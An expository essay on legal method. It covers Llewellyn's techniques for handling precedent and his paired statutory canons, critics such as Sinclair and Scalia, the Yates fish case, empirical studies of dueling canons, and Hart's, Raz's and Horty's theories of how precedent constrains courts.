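Besides requiring honesty, Llewellyn wrote in the 1950 article that a leeway is "correctly available" only when a court uses it to serve what the court sees as the sense of the situation. How much leeway a court has also depends on the need. A drastic reworking of the cases that is proper in an extreme situation would be "abuse and judicial usurpation" if courts did it every day.

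On this view, two judges could confine the same case to its facts in the same words, one properly and one improperly, depending on why they did it. This is a demanding standard for a judge's conscience, but it is hard for anyone else to apply. Llewellyn held that opinions are not meant to report how the judges reached their decision, and do so only by chance. An appellate court can catch a false statement about the record, but it will seldom be able to tell that a judge narrowed a case for a bad reason if the opinion also gives a good one.

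### Starting again from the old materials

The remaining sixteen techniques do more than follow or avoid a single case. Eight are fresh starts from old materials. The 1950 article describes a move that fits this heading, in which a court reviews all the past applications of a rule and restates the "true rule" so that some of the old cases become misapplications and others grow in importance. In the hotel example, the court might collect the decisions on lobbies, cloakrooms and parking lots and announce that they had always rested on the principle that a business must look after property it has taken into its control. The cloakroom case would then be a leading authority, and the lobby case, where nobody on the staff had touched the suitcase, would be a misapplication.

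Later in the book Llewellyn recommended a related procedure, the "area clean-up", in which a court sorts out a whole line of conflicting cases at once and, if necessary, restates the law as a code would. Becht pointed to a 1961 Missouri decision in which Chief Justice Hyde attempted one, but only two other judges joined him. One of his colleagues agreed with the result but wanted to start over with a completely different approach, so judges who agree that the old cases need reworking may still disagree about how to do it.

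With the last eight techniques, a court adds to the usual sources or methods of legal argument, so later courts have more ways of handling a precedent than earlier ones had. This is one reason no list of techniques could be final.

### Changes that pass for following

Llewellyn thought that over the long run the "almost unnoticed changes" in case law matter more than the great cases lawyers and historians tend to remember, such as *MacPherson v Buick*, because the small changes accumulate. A court that believes it is only following precedent may reverse a trend, shift the meaning of a word, or change the way it classifies facts. The judges usually do not notice, or soon forget. A passage quoted in *Llewellyn*, Cooperrider's (1961) review of the book, explains how this can happen. Lawyers think of a common law rule as something that exists apart from any particular wording, so they can recognize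 "the same rule" in seven different formulations. Each restatement can then change the rule a little without anyone noticing.

The New York cases on dangerous goods fit this description well. The court greatly relaxed its test for danger when it moved from the poison in *Thomas* to the exploding bottle, years before Cardozo declared the court committed to the wider rule. Bartlett wrote the bottle opinion, so he had himself loosened the rule that he later defended in *MacPherson*.

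It is harder to show that small changes generally change the law more than the famous cases do. Someone would have to trace many doctrines over several decades and judge how much of the change came from each source. Llewellyn mostly sampled cases from a single court in a single year, so his samples can show courts making small adjustments but not how much those adjustments add up to.

Small changes are also harder to challenge than large ones. The losing party, the newspapers and the legislature can all see when a court overrules a case, but they may find nothing obvious to object to when it shifts the meaning of a word while citing the old cases with approval. Cooperrider thought that lawyers generally accept such adjustments as normal, but that neither they nor the public expect a court to repeatedly adopt solutions well outside existing doctrine because the legislature has failed to act.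 He found Llewellyn unclear about whether courts should do that.

### How Llewellyn gathered his evidence

Llewellyn made his first count from a single opinion day, described in 1950, on which one state court used 26 techniques on its own precedents. For the book he collected more. To show that the techniques were old, he sampled consecutive pages of the New York reports of 1842 and the Ohio reports of 1844. He chose the pages at random, except that he made sure to include the work of Cowen, a New York judge whom he ranked with Cardozo. In the Ohio sample, which had ten cases and only twenty-two pages of opinion, he found three or four ways of following precedent. Courts constantly expanded rules or made fresh starts, but they restricted or avoided only statutes, and nobody suggested overruling anything.

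He then read more recent cases as they came, from New York in 1939, Pennsylvania in 1944 and Ohio in 1953, and found creative choices in ordinary disputes. A random sample from Illinois gave him a rough measure of how often courts used the different techniques. They simply cited an earlier case as authority 39 times, about 72 percent of the total, and used one of the other techniques 15 times. Llewellyn checked samples of such citations and found them accurate.

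Finally, he looked at fifteen states, three from each of five regions. In each state he read current cases until he found four in which the court openly used situation sense, its grasp of what would be a sensible rule for that type of dispute, to test or shape a rule. Needing to read more cases to find four meant the practice was less typical. He considered the evidence from eleven states "striking and conclusive" and that from three others consistent with his thesis but not strong support for it. Alabama was the exception. The survey mainly concerned situation sense, but he added that on the range of techniques for handling authorities there was "no exception" in any of the fifteen.

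Llewellyn thought his best evidence was that lawyers would recognize the techniques on his list. Becht, a law professor, agreed that a lawyer would know every item. Lawyers' recognition of the techniques is good evidence for Llewellyn's claim that the profession accepts them, because lawyers are the right people to ask. It shows much less about how often courts use each technique or how much difference each one makes.

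One weakness of the samples is that Llewellyn classified the cases himself. Cohen wrote in *Llewellyn's Lea-Ways* that the sampling would not satisfy a "fussy social scientist", but after going through the cases himself, he thought state appellate courts probably worked in similar enough ways for the samples to be fairly typical. His main objection was that Llewellyn presented decisions as making good sense without explaining why, as if any competent reader would see it, and judged them with hindsight. Cooperrider adds that Llewellyn admitted his own estimate of a situation often differed from the court's. If he and the judges could disagree about that, two people sorting cases into his categories could disagree too.

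Becht defended the method because he thought a statistical study was impossible here. He argued that an accurate study would need so many fine categories that its figures would mean little, while a study with few categories would hide the differences that matter. That may be true of judgments about good sense, but it is less convincing for the techniques, since Llewellyn had already defined sixty-four of them and counted some in Illinois. A second reader could have sorted the same opinions without seeing Llewellyn's results.

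The coverage is also uneven. Rohan (1963), in *The Common Law Tradition*, observes that most of Llewellyn's illustrations of situation sense come from commercial law, which he knew best, so they are weak evidence about criminal or family cases. The *Introductory Note* (1962) to a law review symposium on the book points out that trial judges may behave differently from appellate judges. Trial judges are much harder to study because they leave nothing equivalent to the written opinions Llewellyn relied on.

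### From many techniques to many answers

Even if every count is accurate, a long list of techniques does not show that most cases have several correct answers. When Llewellyn found three to six techniques in one opinion, they would often all have supported the same result. For example, a court that sides with the hotel guest might follow one case, extend a second and distinguish a third. To show that the case was open, someone would have to find an accepted technique that led to a ruling for the hotel.

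Counting techniques can also understate a court's freedom. A court that turns an old result into a rule uses one technique but must still choose how general to make the rule. For *Thomas*, the earlier table gave 81 possible readings before later cases narrowed them. Dissents, reversals and the losing side's briefs would be a better guide to a court's freedom. In *MacPherson*, Cardozo's and Bartlett's opinions show that accepted techniques could support either side.

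Llewellyn did make a claim about individual cases, which Cooperrider summarizes as the view that competent lawyers can make a perfect legal argument for each side in any case that merits an appeal. The limit to cases that merit an appeal matters a great deal. Suppose thieves take a thousand suitcases from hotel lobbies. In 990 cases the hotel pays because every lawyer would advise it to, in eight the parties dispute what happened, and two reach an appellate court because the law is uncertain. Someone who reads only the appellate reports will find uncertain law in every case, although the law was uncertain in only two of the thousand.

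The Illinois figures are hard to interpret even for appeals. They suggest that courts usually just follow precedent, but a judge may cite a dozen cases for undisputed points and then handle the one disputed precedent creatively, so counting citations could hide the leeway where it matters most. Llewellyn also believed that plain following often conceals creation. But if both open reworking and plain citation are signs of creative choice, it is hard to say what a court without leeway would look like. Supporting that claim requires examples in which we can compare the rule before and after, as with the poison and the bottle.

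Llewellyn's claim in his 1950 article that there is "always" more than one correct answer goes further than the evidence. A court can technically confine almost any case to its facts, and that may be what he had in mind. But he also wrote that a technique is correct only if the court uses it to serve what it sees as good sense. A court that sees only one sensible result therefore has only one correct answer, unless the precedents force it to a result it thinks wrong. If a thief takes a second suitcase from a second lobby, the judges could consider any technique on the list. They could confine the first decision to its facts, but they would have to explain honestly what was special about the first lobby.

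## Paired canons for reading statutes

A court can restate the rule of *Thomas v Winchester* in new language, but it cannot reword an act of Congress. Llewellyn nevertheless argued in his 1950 article that statutes leave courts the same kind of choice that precedents do. The article ends with a table of 28 numbered pairs of canons, with the left column headed "Thrust" and the right column "But Parry", as in fencing. Each canon has a footnote citing at least one case. Llewellyn credited Charles Driscoll with a good part of the work.

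The fixed words of a statute still leave courts a choice, because the legislature has to put its policy into particular words and the courts then have to fit those words into the rest of the law. Llewellyn borrowed a comparison from Jerome Frank, in which the legislature writes the music and the court has to play it. A court can play the same notes in many ways, and its duty is to play them well.

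Statutes also become harder to interpret as they age. When a statute is new, judges can ask what evil the legislators wanted to cure, and committee reports or debates may help. Later, the statute has to cover things nobody imagined. Llewellyn's example was a "dangerous weapon" law of 1840, which he thought could include tommy guns, tear gas or atomic bombs. Legislators in 1840 had no intentions about tear gas, so a court has to ask which meanings the words allow and which reading makes sense now.

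By convention, however, lawyers must argue as if a statute had only one correct meaning. Llewellyn thought this was why the profession had collected opposing canons on almost every point, since each side needs a rule to cite. When both sides can cite a respectable canon, the canons cannot decide the case. Llewellyn concluded that a proposed reading "must be sold, essentially, by means other than the use of the canon". Those means were the good sense of the situation and a simple reading of the words that achieves it. He still called the canons needed tools of argument and thought every lawyer must know them all.

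### What the pairs contain

In many of the pairs, the thrust is a default and the parry is an exception to it, so the two do not contradict each other. Under the twelfth thrust, courts must give effect to plain and unambiguous language. Under its parry, they need not when a literal reading would have absurd or mischievous consequences or would defeat the statute's manifest purpose. Suppose a city ordinance fines any driver who stops on a certain bridge. A driver who stops because a truck has overturned in front of her has broken the ordinance as written, but no sensible judge would fine her.

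Several other pairs work the same way. Courts must give effect to every word, unless the legislature included a word by mistake or the word conflicts with the rest of the statute. They presume that repeated language has the same meaning throughout, unless that would make the statute inconsistent. Four of the parries begin with "not", and roughly two-thirds of the 28 parries can be read as exceptions or limits.

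The second pair is harder to reconcile. Under the first canon, courts will not extend a statute "in derogation of the common law", meaning one that changes judge-made rules. Under the second, they will read such a statute liberally if it is remedial, meaning that it aims to correct a wrong. For example, the common law gave a widow no claim against someone whose carelessness had killed her husband, and legislatures later created one. Such a statute both changes the common law and corrects a wrong. If it allows "children" to sue and a stepchild brings a claim, the first canon favors a narrow reading of "children" and the second a broad one.

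Taken literally, this parry is also an exception, since it exempts remedial statutes from the general rule. But a legislature that changes the common law nearly always believes it is correcting something, so the exception could cover almost every statute the rule governs. A judge can put such a statute under either heading without misdescribing it. The seventh pair has the same weakness. Courts will not apply a statute to past events if it creates a new liability, but they may do so if the statute is remedial and justice requires it.

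Other pairs do not conflict. According to the fourteenth thrust, a judicial decision on the meaning of a term controls once the statute is in force. According to the parry, the practice of executive officers is strong evidence of the true meaning. Suppose a state taxes "carriages" and its tax office has always collected the tax on bicycles. If no court has ruled on the point, the office's practice is strong evidence that bicycles are carriages. If the state's highest court has ruled that they are not, the ruling controls despite the practice. A judge can also follow both halves of the tenth pair, which are that a clause calling for liberal construction does not let a court ignore the statute's unequivocal requirements, and that a court should apply a rule of construction that the statute contains.

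The first and nineteenth pairs contain a real disagreement about what a statute is. In the first, the thrust is that a statute cannot go beyond its text, and the parry is that courts may carry it beyond its text to achieve its purpose. In the nineteenth, the thrust is that courts cannot read in exceptions that the legislature did not make, and the parry is that the letter of a law is only its "bark" and whatever is within the reason of the law is within the law. A judge who accepts one side on principle will usually reject the other, so these pairs may leave an individual judge no choice. The choice exists in the legal system as a whole, which contains judges of both kinds.

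### The critics

For decades, lawyers treated the table as having discredited the canons. In 1992 the *Vanderbilt Law Review* held a symposium on it, where the law professor Daniel Farber called it "fiendishly deconstructive". Sinclair (2006), in *Only a Sith Thinks Like That*, points out that nobody at the symposium or since had examined whether the pairs were valid or really opposed. He compares this to adopting a theory in chemistry because of one extraordinary experiment that nobody had tried to repeat.

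Sinclair, a professor at New York Law School, began with the first seven pairs. For each canon, he read the treatises and the case that Llewellyn cited, and asked what justified the canon and when it applied. Sinclair used only materials available in 1950, to be fair to Llewellyn. He assumed that a canon helps readers find out what the legislature intended, so it gives way to express words or clear evidence of a different intention.

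The first pair looks less contradictory when examined this way. Llewellyn cited a 1921 West Virginia case for the rule that a statute cannot go beyond its text. The case concerned two statutes that might overlap, and the court presumed that a legislature does not intend a statute to encroach on another statute with a different subject more than its purpose requires. This rule is narrower than the one in the table and already takes purpose into account. Llewellyn also cited a passage from the legal encyclopedia *Corpus Juris* for the thrust. It allows courts to rely on necessary implications when a statute is not explicit, but never to contradict the statute's expressed intent. Sinclair observes that the passage supports the parry equally well.

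Sinclair also doubts that every entry in the table is a canon. He uses the term only for a stable verbal formula that courts have used and contested often enough for a judge to rely on it without citing authority. One example is the Latin maxim *expressio unius*, that the mention of one thing excludes others. If some of Llewellyn's entries are only sentences that a court once wrote, the table does not show that judges can find a canon for any result they want.

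Antonin Scalia, the Supreme Court justice who did most to revive the close reading of statutory text, had made similar objections in his 1997 book *A Matter of Interpretation*. He thought some entries, such as the parry in the first pair, were not generally accepted canons, and that courts should discard the bad ones. He argued that most of the other parries show only that a canon is not absolute. For example, courts give words the meaning settled by earlier decisions unless the statute clearly requires another, and Scalia saw nothing wrong with that. In his view, each canon is one indication of meaning and yields to stronger contrary indications.

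The canons also survived the attack, which needs explaining if they are useless. Sinclair takes their long life as a sign that they suit their task, because decision tools without a rational basis do not usually last. Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller, writing for the 1992 symposium, suggested instead that judges turn to canons when they lack the knowledge or inclination to decide a case on policy grounds. A judge with no view about pension regulation, for example, might rely on a rule about commas. Canons would then have the most influence where judges care least about the outcome, which is nearly the opposite of using them to disguise a preference.

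### Deciding when an exception applies

The critics are right about most of the pairs, but someone must still decide whether an exception to a default applies. The driver behind the overturned truck is an easy case. A second driver might stop on the bridge to help an injured cyclist, and a third might stop on the empty bridge at four in the morning to photograph the moon. Fining the second driver is arguably "mischievous". Fining the third is harsh, and whether it defeats the purpose of the ordinance depends on what that purpose was. A judge who thinks the city wanted to keep traffic moving may let her off, while one who thinks it wanted to spare the police from arguing about excuses will fine her.

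Sinclair accepts much of this. He opposes turning the canons into fixed rules, because whether a canon applies depends on whether its reasons hold in the particular case, and he says a judge must understand a statute's context and purpose to use most canons properly. But if a canon works only for a reader who already knows the purpose, it cannot supply that purpose, whether the reader is a judge or an AI agent with a list of canons. Sinclair suggests that the fairest reading of Llewellyn's table is that it shows a canon needs outside support.

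Sinclair and Llewellyn differ on what the outside support is. Sinclair thinks a judge should look for what the enacting legislature intended. Llewellyn agreed when the legislature had a known goal in mind, but for unforeseen circumstances he wanted the sense that a court can draw from the words. In the bridge case, both judges would start with the council's reasons for passing the ordinance. If the third driver had been a delivery robot that the council hadn't foreseen, Llewellyn's judge would also have to work out what sense the words could be given.

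A default with exceptions can still constrain. The words are against the photographer, so she has to show why they should not apply. How much that matters depends on how strong a showing the courts demand. If she must show absurdity, she loses. If any conflict with the judge's view of the statute's purpose is enough, the default constrains hardly anyone. The twelfth parry lists absurdity and conflict with "manifest purpose" side by side, as if they were equally demanding.

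Scalia and Bryan Garner, a writer on legal language, tried to reduce this freedom in *Reading Law* (2012), which sets out 57 valid canons. According to *The Canon Wars* (2018), they promised to make the law more certain and predictable. The law professor William Eskridge doubted that mechanically applying a handful of canons could fully answer a question of interpretation. Garvin's *Intangible Fish and the Gulf of Understanding* (2017) reports Eskridge's objection, in *New Textualism and Normative Canons* (2013), that even an approved list lets judges cherry-pick in complex cases. Choosing among the canons requires a value judgment, which often depends on what the judge thinks the statute is for.

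### A fish as a tangible object

In August 2007 a Florida conservation officer boarded the *Miss Katie*, a commercial fishing boat in federal waters in the Gulf of Mexico. He measured 72 red grouper shorter than the legal minimum of twenty inches, most by less than an inch. He had them put in crates and told the captain, John Yates, to keep them separate from the rest of the catch until the boat reached port. Yates instead had a crew member throw them overboard and replace them with other fish from the catch.

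Possessing the fish was only a civil offense. But federal prosecutors also charged Yates under a criminal statute with a maximum sentence of twenty years. It punishes anyone who destroys or conceals "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation. Congress passed it in 2002 as part of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, after the energy company Enron collapsed and its auditor turned out to have destroyed documents. Yates received thirty days. He argued that the statute did not cover fish, and in 2015 the Supreme Court agreed by five to four.

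In *Yates v. United States* (2015), Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for four of the five justices in the majority, and Justice Samuel Alito supplied the fifth vote in a separate opinion. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, joined by Scalia and two others. None of the justices denied that a fish is a tangible object in ordinary English. They disagreed about whether the surrounding text narrowed the phrase, and they drew on largely the same evidence.

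| Evidence | Ginsburg, for Yates | Alito, for Yates | Kagan, against Yates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The section's heading mentions only records | Suggests a narrow meaning | Suggests a narrow meaning | A heading cannot limit plain text |
| The section's place in the criminal code | It follows specialized crimes, so it is specialized too | Not used | Congress was numbering new sections in order of date |
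| Each provision should do some work | A broad reading makes another section redundant | Not used | Each section covers conduct that the other does not |
| Words in a list have something in common | These are things that hold information | These are things similar to records or documents | These are things that can serve as evidence |
| The verbs include "falsifies" and "makes a false entry in" | They fit records | They fit records | A verb need not fit every noun |
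| Similar laws use similar words | The older model had milder penalties and no record-keeping verbs | Not used | Those laws cover objects of every kind |
| Doubt about a criminal law favors the defendant | Supports Yates | Not used | No doubt remains |

The redundancy argument raises a conflict that is not in Llewellyn's table. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act also made it a crime to destroy a "record, document, or other object" to keep it out of an official proceeding. Ginsburg reasoned that if "tangible object" covers everything, this other section adds nothing, because a federal official proceeding is already a federal matter. Kagan answered that the sections overlap but are not identical. The "tangible object" section covers FBI investigations, which are not official proceedings, and only the other section covers lawsuits between private parties.

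Kagan then used the same two sections against Ginsburg. Courts normally presume that identical words in one act have the same meaning, but on Ginsburg's reading "object" meant any object in one section and only an information-storing object in the other. Her reading reduces the overlap between the sections but makes the wording inconsistent, while Kagan's keeps the wording consistent but leaves more overlap. In Llewellyn's table, the rule about giving effect to every word and the rule about consistent meaning are both thrusts, the sixteenth and the seventeenth. Two default rules can therefore conflict before any exception is considered.

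The canon about lists raised the same problem of generality that the New York judges had faced with the mislabeled poison. When general words follow specific ones, courts often limit the general words to things of the same kind, but records and documents share more than one trait that could define the kind. Ginsburg chose things that preserve information, which leaves out a fish. Kagan pointed out that records and documents also provide information to investigators, as an undersized fish does. In her view, throwing a fish overboard obstructs an inquiry just as throwing a logbook overboard would.

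Alito's opinion was shorter and rested on the nouns, the verbs and the heading. He asked, "How does one make a false entry in a fish?" He wrote that none of the three points would have been enough alone, but that together they tipped the case. Kagan replied that three mistaken arguments do not improve when added together. She may have been too quick, since several weak clues can together make a strong case if each has some force, but her main objection was that none of the three had any.

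The justices also disagreed about when the canons apply. Kagan argued that the list canons resolve ambiguity but cannot create it, and that the rule favoring defendants applies only if a reasonable doubt remains after every other tool has been used. Ginsburg held that context can make a phrase ambiguous even when each of its words is clear. Kagan accused Ginsburg's side of using canons that "apparently switch on and off whenever convenient", because it used them to limit "object" in one section but not in the other.

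Garvin concludes that the larger differences came from two ways of applying one canon, that words have their ordinary meaning. He also thinks that each side followed its sense of the case and that both outcomes were reasonable. The division was not obviously political, since Kagan, a liberal, had been on the same side of a five-to-four vote as Scalia, Anthony Kennedy and Clarence Thomas only twice before.

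Llewellyn's emphasis on good sense explains the narrow reading better than the broad one. The narrow reading spares people a potential twenty-year sentence for trivial tampering, and Ginsburg said the broad reading worried her for that reason. Kagan agreed that the statute was a bad law, too broad and with penalties that were too high, but she voted to apply it anyway because rewriting it was a job for Congress. Llewellyn's 1950 article allowed for such a case, accepting that a court may apply an established rule literally, against good sense, if it "in honest conscience feels forced by its office" to do so. Kagan evidently felt forced, while Ginsburg, reading the same statute, did not.

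The statute still ruled out some answers. No justice suggested that a captain who threw a logbook overboard would be innocent, and Ginsburg's reading would also cover a computer server or a hard drive. The justices could choose how far beyond such objects, if at all, the statute reached.

### How often canons fail to settle the matter

One case can show that canons sometimes support both sides, but not how often. Krishnakumar (2016), in *Dueling Canons*, made the first targeted study of what she calls dueling, in which the majority and the dissent in one Supreme Court case use the same interpretive tool to support opposite results. She studied the Roberts Court (the Supreme Court under John Roberts, chief justice since 2005). Both sides in *Yates* claimed the canons about lists, but this doesn't count as dueling because no single opinion had a five-justice majority.

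Scalia and other textualists, who give priority to the words of a statute, had long complained that judges can find support for anything in a statute's purpose or in the records of congressional debates. Krishnakumar's results do not favor the textualists' tools. The justices dueled extensively over the meaning of the text and at far lower rates over legislative history, purpose and intent. Their rates of dueling over dictionaries, canons about language, and the rule that a court should read an act as a whole were almost the same as their rates for the tools that textualists distrust. Precedent and arguments about practical consequences produced more dueling than most of the canons did. She also found that the canons did not seem to make justices vote against their ideology.

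Dueling is a reasonable measure of whether a tool constrains, because a tool that both sides can use has not settled the dispute between them. But it misses cases where the losing side ignores a canon that it cannot answer. Because it requires a dissent, it also leaves out cases in which a canon helped all nine justices agree. The Supreme Court hears mostly uncertain cases, so dueling there may not show how well canons constrain judges in easier ones.

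Canons may matter less to the result than the quarrels over them suggest. In a report on 603 opinions from the Roberts Court, SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Supreme Court, gives the share of opinions that cited each kind of argument:

| Kind of argument | Share of opinions |
|---|---|
| Supreme Court precedent | 52.6% |
| Plain statutory text | 44.8% |
| Practical consequences | 33.7% |
| Canons about language, including the whole-act rule | 32.3% |

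The justices used substantive canons, which favor a policy such as leniency to criminal defendants, much less often. Only about 4 percent of the 603 opinions relied mainly on one. Krishnakumar's later *Reconsidering Substantive Canons* found them in 11.0 percent of Scalia's opinions and 11.7 percent of Thomas's, mostly mentioned in passing or in support of another argument. That fits Llewellyn's view that something other than the canon persuades, although a canon cited as secondary support can still influence an undecided judge.

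In *Change, Creation, and Unpredictability in Statutory Interpretation*, Mendelson tested the claim that canons make interpretation predictable. She tracked more than thirty canons through the first ten years of the Roberts Court and recorded whether the justices applied each one they considered. They declined to apply even the most widely used canons at least 20 to 30 percent of the time. They declined to apply the rule favoring criminal defendants, and the presumption that federal law does not displace state law, about half the time.

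These figures do not by themselves prove that the canons are arbitrary. Scalia expected canons to yield to stronger evidence, and a canon that applied every time would be a command rather than an aid. The fifty-fifty rate for criminal defendants is also less surprising if the rule is a last resort, as Kagan described it, because opinions will often mention it only to explain that the other tools have removed the doubt. Lawyers can plan for exceptions they can foresee, but Mendelson found that the reasons for refusing a canon were often hard to anticipate, which does count against predictability.

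Canons were less useful for predicting results in the many cases where the justices considered several of them. Suppose the justices apply each of two canons three times in four, and the two support opposite sides in a case. Each side's lawyer can correctly tell her client that the Court usually follows the canon in their favor, yet at least one of them will lose. A list of canons, even with a success rate for each, does not predict the result without some rule for ranking them.

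Mendelson also found that some long-established canons had almost disappeared, that the Court had invented others, and that the canons in use did not match those that congressional staff accept. These findings weaken another defense of canons, that they give Congress a stable background for drafting statutes. Inventing canons has remained controversial. In 2022 the Court relied on a presumption that Congress does not give agencies extraordinary regulatory power unless it clearly says so. Kagan, dissenting again, complained that such canons "magically appear" when the text would frustrate the majority's broader goals.

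More recently, *Textualism's Defining Moment* argues that textualists should define their method better and drop its most activist or idiosyncratic doctrines. Dropping these would leave judges fewer canons to choose from. It would do less to settle disputes over the text itself, because Krishnakumar found the justices dueling extensively over the text, and any textualist list would have to keep it.

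## What precedent rules out even when courts may distinguish

Several legal philosophers accept every technique on Llewellyn's list, including narrowing, extending and distinguishing earlier cases, but believe that a court using them honestly still cannot reach some results. They try to work out which results those are.

### Hart on rules with exceptions

H. L. A. Hart, Oxford's professor of jurisprudence, compared precedent to teaching by example in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). One father tells his son that every man and boy must take off his hat on entering a church. Another takes off his own hat and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The second boy has to work out what to copy. He may wonder whether he must use the same hand, or whether he may put the hat back on inside. He usually gets it right, because he knows roughly what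 adults care about and what a church is for.

Hart thought that written rules are similarly uncertain in borderline cases, and he called this open texture. A rule against vehicles in the park plainly covers a car. But the people who wrote it never thought about a child's electric toy car, so whoever decides whether the rule covers the toy has to choose between the child's fun and the peace of the park. Canons of interpretation reduce this uncertainty but don't remove it, because they are also general rules whose words need interpretation.

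Hart conceded that much of what Llewellyn had said was true of English case law. He agreed that lawyers have no single method for finding the rule in a case, but observed that in the vast majority of decided cases they have very little doubt about it, and that the summary law reporters print above the judgment is "usually correct enough". No wording of the rule is uniquely correct, but lawyers tend to agree that a given wording will do for the dispute in hand. A court that accepts a precedent may still narrow its rule by distinguishing, or widen the rule by dropping a restriction, and nobody can list in advance all the differences that might justify distinguishing. Even so, he wrote, the English system has over time produced a vast number of rules as definite as any statute.

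Hart gave no figures for this. The clear disputes that never reach an appeal would strengthen his point, and Llewellyn's claim about perfect arguments for both sides did not cover them.

Hart and Llewellyn differ more over how exceptions affect a rule. Hart quoted a remark from *The Bramble Bush* that rules matter because they help people predict what judges will do, and are otherwise "pretty playthings". He thought that people who talk this way are often disappointed absolutists, who discover that rules have exceptions nobody can list and conclude that there are no rules. He replied that "a rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule". For example, someone who breaks a promise to visit a friend in order to look after a person who is dangerously ill has a good excuse, but people still have to keep their promises.

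Hart also answered the argument that a supreme court cannot break the law because nobody can correct it. In a game with an official scorer, the scorer's rulings are final and the scorer is not answerable to anyone, but the scoring rule still excludes some scores. A scorer who records a run when the batsman never moved has broken that rule. If the score were whatever the scorer chose, the players would be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion".

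Hart's promise example gives his argument less support than it needs, because most people agree on what excuses a broken promise, and the person who made the promise cannot invent new excuses. A promise to visit "unless I decide otherwise" would not bind anybody. But in case law, the court that wants to escape a rule often writes the exception itself.

### Raz's two conditions

Edward Levi, an American law professor, studied the New York cases on dangerous goods in 1949 and concluded that common law rules "change from case to case and are remade with each case". A. W. B. Simpson, a historian of English law, called this a paradox. Rules are meant to make decisions consistent, and a rule that every court can rewrite seems unable to do that.

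The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, building on Simpson's work, gave the best-known answer in 1979. A court that distinguishes a precedent may change the earlier rule only by adding a condition that narrows it. The narrowed rule must still support the result in the case that introduced the original rule, and in any later case that relied on it.

In the *Introduction* to *The Logic of Precedent*, the philosopher John Horty (2025) illustrates these conditions with a family. Jo and Jack have agreed to treat each other's decisions about their children as precedents. Emma has done her chores and homework but has not finished her dinner. She asks to stay up and watch television, and Jo agrees because Emma is nine now. The next night Max, who is twelve, asks Jack for the same thing. Max has done his chores but has not finished his dinner or his homework, and Jack wants to refuse.

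Jack may change Jo's rule to "Children of nine or over can stay up, unless they have not finished their homework". This narrows the rule and still lets Emma watch television. He may not change it to "Girls can stay up", because that rule would cover a seven-year-old girl, whom Jo's rule left out. Nor may he change it to "Children of nine or over who have finished their dinner can stay up". That rule is narrower, but Emma had not finished her dinner, so it would make Jo's decision wrong.

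Taken literally, Raz's conditions still leave a court much room. If Emma asked on a Monday, Jack could limit the rule to children of nine or over who ask on Mondays. This narrows the rule and supports Emma's result, but it is as arbitrary as the rule about redheaded Walpoles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses two ways to tighten the conditions. Raz suggested that a later court should make only the changes the earlier court would have made if faced with the new facts. Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, proposed a presumption against distinguishing. According to the encyclopedia, judges do not regularly observe either limit.

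The conditions also seem arbitrary. Horty asks why a court that changes a rule to improve it should be limited to improvements that narrow the rule and preserve the old result. His book offers an answer that does not treat precedents as rules.

### The reason model

Horty calls his account the reason model. It develops a proposal by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond and uses methods from research on artificial intelligence and law. On this account, an earlier decision leaves behind a ranking of reasons, and a later court must not contradict the ranking. The definitions are short, and Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, sets them out:

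- A factor is a legally significant fact that favors one side.
- A case consists of the factors that were present, the side that won, and the court's reason, which is one or more of the winner's factors.
- The decision ranks the court's reason above every factor, and every combination of factors, that the loser had in that case. A reason that includes all of the court's factors and some others ranks above them too.
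- A court may reach a new decision if the ranking it creates does not conflict with the rankings from earlier cases.

Let L be the set of factors favoring the losing side, and let R be the court's reason. The decision establishes U < V for every U ⊆ L and every V ⊇ R, where V contains only factors favoring the winning side. A body of cases is inconsistent if it yields both U < V and V < U for some pair of reasons.

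We can use the stolen suitcase as an example if we add some facts. Factors marked p favor the plaintiff, who is the guest, and factors marked d favor the defendant, which is the hotel.

| Factor | Favors | In the lobby case? |
|---|---|---|
| p1: The thief struck while the guest was registering | Guest | Yes |
| p2: The hotel knew of earlier thefts | Guest | Yes |
| p3: A porter had taken charge of the bag | Guest | No |
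| d1: The guest left the bag out of her sight | Hotel | Yes |
| d2: A sign disclaimed responsibility for bags | Hotel | Yes |
| d3: The guest had refused a free locker | Hotel | No |

The court ruled for the guest because the thief struck while she was registering, so its reason was p1. It ranked p1 above d1, above d2, and above the two together. It did not rank p2 by itself against anything, because it did not rest its decision on the earlier thefts.

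Each of the six factors can be present or absent, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible cases. The lobby case settles more or fewer of them depending on how a later court reads it.

| What the precedent settles | Requirements | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Only identical cases | All six factors the same | 1 |
| Cases at least as strong for the guest | p1 and p2 present, d3 absent | 8 |
| Cases covered by the ranking (the reason model) | p1 present, d3 absent | 16 |
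| Every case covered by the rule "p1 wins" | p1 present | 32 |

Even a court that confines the lobby case to its facts should apply it beyond identical cases, to any case where the guest's claim is at least as strong. Suppose everything is the same except that the hotel has no sign. The new guest's claim is stronger, so a court that rejects it implies that the lobby case was wrong. Eight cases are at least as strong for the guest. They have p1 and p2 but not d3, and each of the other three factors may be present or absent (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). Horty calls this theory the a fortiori model, and Mullins calls it the result model. It does not depend on the reason that the court gave, and Mullins links it to Goodhart's test of material facts.

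The reason model doubles the number because it uses that reason. Suppose a guest leaves her bag out of sight while she registers at a hotel that has never had a theft, and a thief takes it. Her case is weaker than the first guest's because p2 is missing. But the lobby court ranked registration above the unattended bag without relying on the earlier thefts, so the new guest must win. Four of the sixteen cases contain no factor for the hotel, so the guest would win those without any precedent, and the ranking decides the other twelve.

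The last reading treats "p1 wins" as a rule without exceptions. The American legal theorists Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin defend a view of this kind, in which a common law rule controls every case it covers until a court with the necessary authority overrules it. That would make the law more predictable. It would also mean that the lobby court had decided what happens to guests who refuse a locker, although nobody in the lobby case had offered the guest one.

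### What a new factor does

On the reason model, a precedent can limit the reasons available to a court that is free to choose the winner. Sixteen of the 64 cases contain both p1 and d3, and in each of them the court may rule for either side because the lobby case did not rank d3. If it rules for the hotel, however, its reason must include the refused locker. The lobby court ranked p1 above d1, so the later court cannot rule against the guest only because she left her bag out of sight, even if the judges believe that she should lose for that reason.

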